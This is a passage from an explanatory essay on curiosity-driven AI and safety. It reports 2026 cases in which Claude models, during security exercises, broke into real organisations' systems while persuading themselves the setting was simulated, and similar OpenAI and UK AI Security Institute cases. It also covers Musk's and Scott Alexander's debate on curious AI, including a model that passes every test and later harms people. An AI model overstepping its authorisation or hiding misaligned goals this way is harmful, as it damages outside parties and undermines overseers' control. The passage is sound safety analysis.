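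A more immediate benefit of open-ended methods is in testing, where they can generate varied attacks on a model that developers can use to find weak safeguards. Sheth and colleagues accept that this is an important benefit. Exploration can turn an untested state into a tested one, as it can when raters judge rare answers, provided it happens in isolation and someone acts on the results.

Some researchers also hope that groups of agents will learn to cooperate without outside control. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last in a less restricted one, and that agents can also cooperate to cause harm.

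### Real systems reached during tests

Several incidents in 2026 involved agents with a fixed task, which allows a comparison with open-ended agents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. In the exercises, the models had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional setting. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. The models also ran without the extra cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

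Anthropic's first report, from July, calls the exercises "open-ended" only in the sense that the models could choose their own method. The goal was fixed, and the task ended when a model found it. The September assessment found that the models never deviated from trying to solve their exercises. It attributed their behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

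The three models that Anthropic studied in depth went wrong in different ways:

- Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed the run with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this.
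- An internal research model stopped once it realised that the systems were real. In most replays, however, it continued.

Anthropic had never tested an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its intended limits, which closely fits the definition of an untested state. A weak safeguard can go unnoticed when such a state is rare. Anthropic's first search found only three incidents in 141,006 test runs, but this was probably mainly because the situation rarely arose. In a simulated version of it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behaviour in the real world.

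Models can take unauthorised actions even without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it again took unauthorised actions. OpenAI also disclosed in July that some of its most advanced models had hacked a start-up during a security test, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026).

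Agents can therefore reach untested states without a curiosity drive. A difficult task gives a persistent agent reason to try unfamiliar options, and each run in Anthropic's four cases lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Removing novelty bonuses from training wouldn't remove this source of risk. The incidents don't show that such bonuses are harmless, because nobody compared similar models trained with and without one. Anthropic didn't find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it found that more alignment training reduced it.

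### Curiosity as a safeguard

Elon Musk has argued for years that curiosity would make AI safer. When he introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he called a "maximally curious and truth-seeking" AI the safest kind (Fortune, 2023). He reasoned that an AI trying to understand the universe would find a universe with humanity more interesting than one without it, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this approach to programming morality directly, because someone would have to choose whose morality to use.

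Musk repeated in July 2026 that a truth-seeking and curious AI would "foster humanity", according to a transcript on Cockatoo. He most recently made the full argument on 20 October 2026, in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, which the Chinese news site Huxiu published in translation as *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). Musk said that a curious system would value human civilisation as an example of evolution worth studying, and that a society spreading to several planets would offer it far more information than a dead universe. He added that the system's values matter so much to him because people wouldn't be able to give binding orders to an AI vastly more intelligent than they are.

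In an interview broadcast on 1 December, also translated by Huxiu, Musk praised the different goal of maximising humanity's collective freedom of action. He had heard of it at a safety conference years earlier. This goal would protect people more directly because it wouldn't depend on whether the AI finds them interesting.

The blogger Scott Alexander had replied to the original plan in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He sympathises with the aim, since giving an AI exactly today's values could prevent moral progress. But he points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their research usually harms the flies. He argues that a curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also scan everyone and then study simulations that take few resources to run. Once it had learned enough about people,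 it might prefer to study something else.

How well these objections apply depends on what kind of curiosity the AI has. An interest in people based on visit counts or information gain could run out, because both bonuses fade. One based on surprise might last, but it would favour noise. Alexander similarly argues that random noise is more complex than humans by some formal measures.

The alarm machine shows another problem, because the agent that sought information permanently gave up the varied display. Such an agent protects something only while it expects to learn more by keeping it than by destroying it.

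Musk's argument is stronger if humanity is open-ended. People keep producing new art, science and institutions, and much of this makes sense in retrospect, so an AI rewarded for learnable novelty might never run out of it. But a superintelligent observer may be able to predict human inventions as easily as the imagined alien predicts aircraft designs. Humanity would also have to remain a better source of novelty than anything the AI could build in its place. Even then, the AI would have a reason to keep people inventive, but no direct reason to keep them happy or free.

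Alexander also objects that nobody knows how to give an AI the intended kind of curiosity. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour. For example, an AI might be curious about everything that exists but not about things that don't exist yet. It could pass every test and later forbid people to have children because they would complicate what it was studying.

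Alexander would therefore rather build an AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop if something went wrong. Musk doubts that anyone could give such orders to a superintelligence. If he is right, Alexander's alternative loses its main advantage, but nobody could correct an AI that had learned curiosity badly either.
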